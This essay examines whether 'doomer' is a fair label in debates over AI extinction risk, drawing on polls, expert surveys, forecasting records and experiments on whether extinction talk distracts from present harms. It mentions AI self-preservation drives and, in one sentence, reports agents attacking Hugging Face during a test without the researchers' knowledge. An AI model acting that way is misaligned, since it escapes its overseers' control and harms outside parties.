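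Ordinary Americans are more pessimistic than researchers. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that when YouGov asked 1,770 adults in October 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity, 53 per cent chose "somewhat" or "very" likely. Someone who puts the chance at 20 per cent could answer "somewhat likely". In the same poll, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The exit poll of November 2026 asked about AI's harm to society in general, not about extinction. If everyone who thinks AI might well destroy humanity is a doomer, the word covers about half of American adults, which is too many for it to identify a distinct group.

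### What the two sides disagree about

There is some evidence that beliefs about AI risk cluster together. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, mostly academics. Those who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could always switch it off and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Respondents who expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves tended to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field calls the two outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

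These clusters are not sharply separated. Of Field's respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Only 17 per cent agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. That view was unpopular even among the industry staff in the sample, though this doesn't show that safety work does startups no harm.

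Field found that people who knew less about AI safety research were less concerned, and suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Of the respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to stay switched on and gain resources. But concern may also lead people to read about the subject, and critics who compare AI safety to a religion would expect believers to know its texts best. The link was also weak, with a correlation of −0.23 between knowing this term and thinking the risks overstated. Field also gave respondents one of four short articles at random, three of them warnings, and saw no clear change in their opinions.

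Field emailed 1,090 people, and only about 10 per cent responded. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study, so comparisons between professions are shaky.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from nearly eight years of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many well-known AI researchers and executives. They found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones about existential risk. They then paired each pessimistic argument with each optimistic one by a different speaker and looked for the premises where the two first diverged.

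About 40 per cent of these basic disagreements were over causes, such as whether competing AI systems would keep one another in check. Another 26 per cent were over forecasts, 19 per cent over present facts and only 11 per cent over values. Koçak and colleagues compared Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, and found that both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. But LeCun expects abilities to arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and thinks there would be no second chance after a failure.

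Guests on one podcast are a small and unusual group, and people don't always give their real reasons in public. The language models could also have misread some arguments, although two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 they checked. If the result holds, "doomer" is fairest when it describes a forecast and least fair when it implies that someone is gloomy or dislikes technology. Koçak and colleagues worry that the dispute may become one about identity, even though evidence could still reduce the disagreement.

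### Whether anyone can test the predictions

Critics have long compared fear of AI to religious faith. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* article in which critics said the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". Its title summarizes the reply that if the possible harm is large enough, even a small chance of it deserves attention. That is a good reason to investigate a danger, but it would apply equally to any sufficiently terrible story, so it can't replace evidence that the danger from AI is plausible.

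The computer scientist Cal Newport argues more specifically that people who have debated superintelligence for years began with a hypothetical and gradually came to treat it as certain to arrive. This is plausible for some people, but not all the AI researchers who answered the surveys had spent years in that debate.

Critics are partly right that the predictions can't be tested. Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence will kill everybody can always say that the systems built so far weren't powerful enough. A prediction is easier to test if it has a date, especially if it is also bold. Someone who gives a 95 per cent chance of extinction within ten years will look very foolish if nothing happens. Ten uneventful years would barely count against Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade, because he also thinks humanity will probably survive. If we began by thinking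 that a forecast of 10 per cent and a forecast of 1 per cent were equally likely to be right, those ten years would lower the probability we give the first only from 50 to about 48 per cent. Critics usually aim this objection at extreme estimates, but moderate ones are harder to refute.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific although no data support it. Geoffrey Hinton partly agrees. He says in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, but that 10 per cent seems "not an unreasonable estimate". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got an estimate of 10 per cent. The models had learned from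 text in which people argue about p(doom), so their estimate does not independently confirm anyone's opinion.

A lack of data doesn't justify an estimate of zero either. Without a record of past cases, forecasters can at most make shorter-term predictions and let others score them. Some of the people most worried about AI do this. The AI Futures Project, known for a scenario in which AI automates its own development and endangers humanity, helps run a yearly forecasting survey. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the scores. Being right about test scores doesn't make someone right about extinction, but people whose beliefs were purely a matter of faith would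 have no reason to publish their mistakes.

The other common objection is that past predictions of doom have failed. In the R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, published in September 2026, Marc Hyden put Coxon's warning alongside the supposed Mayan prophecy of 2012 and a climate forecast he attributes to Greta Thunberg. But the failure of a Mayan prophecy isn't evidence about software. Also, nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, so anyone who looks back will find only failed ones, whether or not the danger was real.

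A stronger version of the argument would use smaller warnings from the same people. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics can fairly count that as a false alarm, though the people who worried about agents escaping from tests can now point to what happened in July 2026. Hyden himself wants companies to respond to the danger by restraining themselves without a law, and many of the people he compares to doomsday prophets would welcome that restraint.

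### Sacks's case against the "doomer narratives"

In August 2025, David Sacks declared that the doomers were wrong. He based this on claims about the present, which are easier to check. *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) sets out Sacks's reasons.

Sacks's main point, that the leading models were close in ability and kept overtaking one another, has held up well, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were still nearly equal in November 2026. His case is weaker if he means that AI won't speed up its own development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a September 2026 essay that internal results had made him more confident that progress could extend into "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes the essay.

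Sacks also welcomed open-source models, which he said offered 80 to 90 per cent of the ability at 10 to 20 per cent of the cost. This claim is hard to check because nobody has agreed what 80 per cent of an ability means. Open models remain an alternative to the large companies, but businesses have paid Anthropic and OpenAI tens of billions of dollars. Whether open models are reassuring depends on the danger, since they make it harder for one company to control everything, but nobody can recall one that turns out to be dangerous.

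His most important prediction for startups was a division of labour in which large companies would supply general models and startups would build products for particular jobs. He called this "great news for the startup ecosystem". Many startups do work this way, but model developers now sell successful products of their own, such as Claude Code, and the number of AI venture deals fell in the first nine months of 2026. Fear of catastrophe probably isn't the main reason for these setbacks.

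Later events have most undermined the claim that humans remain firmly in control. Sacks wrote that models "must be heavily prompted", that people have to check their output, and that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. People had set the original task, as Sacks could point out, but the agents chose to attack another company without being told to, which is the kind of step safety advocates worry about.

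Finally, he thought "apocalyptic predictions of job loss" were as overhyped as AGI. Employment had not collapsed by the end of 2026, so he is right so far, though Lichtenberg noted some early signs of disruption, including a jump in layoffs in July 2025. But whether AI will take many jobs is a separate question from whether it endangers humanity, since either could happen without the other.

Even the points that have held up refute only pessimistic arguments that require a single company to be far ahead. Among the podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues studied, the most common pessimistic argument was that a superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for people, and another was that the technology would outpace human oversight. Neither argument requires such a lead.

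### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics think alarm does harm even when it is sincere. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, has complained that talk of extinction puts young people off careers in AI. That would hurt startups, which need to recruit them, but his evidence was anecdotal. The best-studied complaint is that stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does through bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

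*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American. Participants saw five headlines about either AI threatening humanity, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes and how serious these would be.

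In the first experiment, headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised the rating for present harms by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered it. The second experiment gave critics the most support, because people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The third and largest experiment didn't reproduce the drop, and people in all its groups thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

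*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes called the danger "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, so any bias she had was probably against the people her study vindicated. The experiments are limited, because reading five headlines once is very different from months of news coverage, and because Hoes and Gilardi studied individuals rather than legislators or foundations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention are still unknown. Funding may involve a trade-off even if individual worry doesn't, because money spent on one risk can't be spent on another.

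*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) divides that institutional version into four claims: that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and makes politicians legislate for the future instead of the present. The paper finds little evidence for any of the four. For example, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and executives were influential long before they talked about extinction. Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes, a present harm, in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047, which was meant to prevent future catastrophes.

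Newsom's decisions show that a government can deal with both subjects, but they don't show what California's legislators would have done with the hours they spent on SB 1047. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are possible. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so he is not a neutral judge. Still, the burden of proof is on the people who claim that distraction happens, and so far they have mostly asserted it.

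### What the word does to an argument

"Doomer" is a useful short label for a person who thinks AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe. It fits in a headline, and readers who see it know roughly what the article is about. But the word is misleading when it suggests more than readers can safely conclude.

One objection to "doomer" is that it makes a forecast sound like part of someone's character. A person can lower their estimate of the risk from 30 per cent to 10 after reading a good paper, but it is harder to stop being a doomer, especially if their friends and colleagues are doomers too. In a 2009 essay, Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, argued that people can't have a fruitful argument about anything that has become part of their identity. But people who worry about AI had their own forums, organisations and vocabulary long before the label became popular, so it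 may have described an existing group more than it created one. Groups also sometimes adopt an insult until it stops being offensive, though most people who worry about AI haven't adopted this one.

The complaint that the label merges different estimates is easier to confirm. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, defines doomers as people who predict a catastrophic outcome. It then treats Hubinger's warning as part of their return, although someone who puts the chance of extinction at slightly more than 10 per cent expects humanity to survive. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) also uses "AI doomers" without saying how high a person's estimate must be for the label to apply.

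A reader who commented on Hanania's article argued that a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent chance of extinction call for much the same response, which is to make the chance far smaller. That is right about modest precautions, such as testing a model before release, but not about a permanent ban on advanced AI. Someone with a p(doom) of 90 per cent could accept giving up all the benefits of advanced AI, while someone at 10 per cent might reasonably think that too great a sacrifice. For startups, a a modest precaution could mean that a customer has to file a report, while a ban would mean that a model is never released.

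"Doomer" also suggests the resignation of the man in the internet cartoon, which few people in the AI debate share. Coxon, for instance, called for more coordination among AI companies, which suggests he thought the outcome could still be changed.

It is much less clear whether the label silences employees. If executives admit to fear only in private, as Coxon said, they may be afraid of ridicule, but they could equally be afraid of upsetting investors. The label didn't stop other experts from speaking up that week. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. But counting the people who speak in public can't show how many stayed silent. Researchers could ask employees for their p(doom) twice, once anonymously and once for publication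 under their names, and compare the answers.

Labels for the other side can do the same damage. People call anyone who opposes a particular safety law an "accelerationist". A third of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey felt most optimistic about faster progress, and few of them can belong to the online accelerationist movement. "Denier" is worse, because it comes from arguments about climate change, where it means someone who rejects a scientific consensus. AI researchers have no such consensus, since a quarter of them put the risk at 1 per cent or less and another quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. Field lists both "doomer" and "accelerationist" as name-calling, and uses "AI risk skepticism" for doubts about the danger.

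No well-known experiment has tested the word "doomer". Hoes and Gilardi varied the headlines' topics, but not how they labelled people. A similar experiment could show everyone the same warning about AI and describe the speaker to some participants as an "AI doomer", to others as an "AI safety advocate", and to the rest as a researcher who puts the risk at 10 per cent. Participants would then guess the speaker's p(doom) and say how far they trusted the warning. If the first group guessed 80 per cent, the word would have misled them about the speaker's beliefs. If all three groups guessed about the same figure but the first trusted the speaker less, the word would have served only as an insult.
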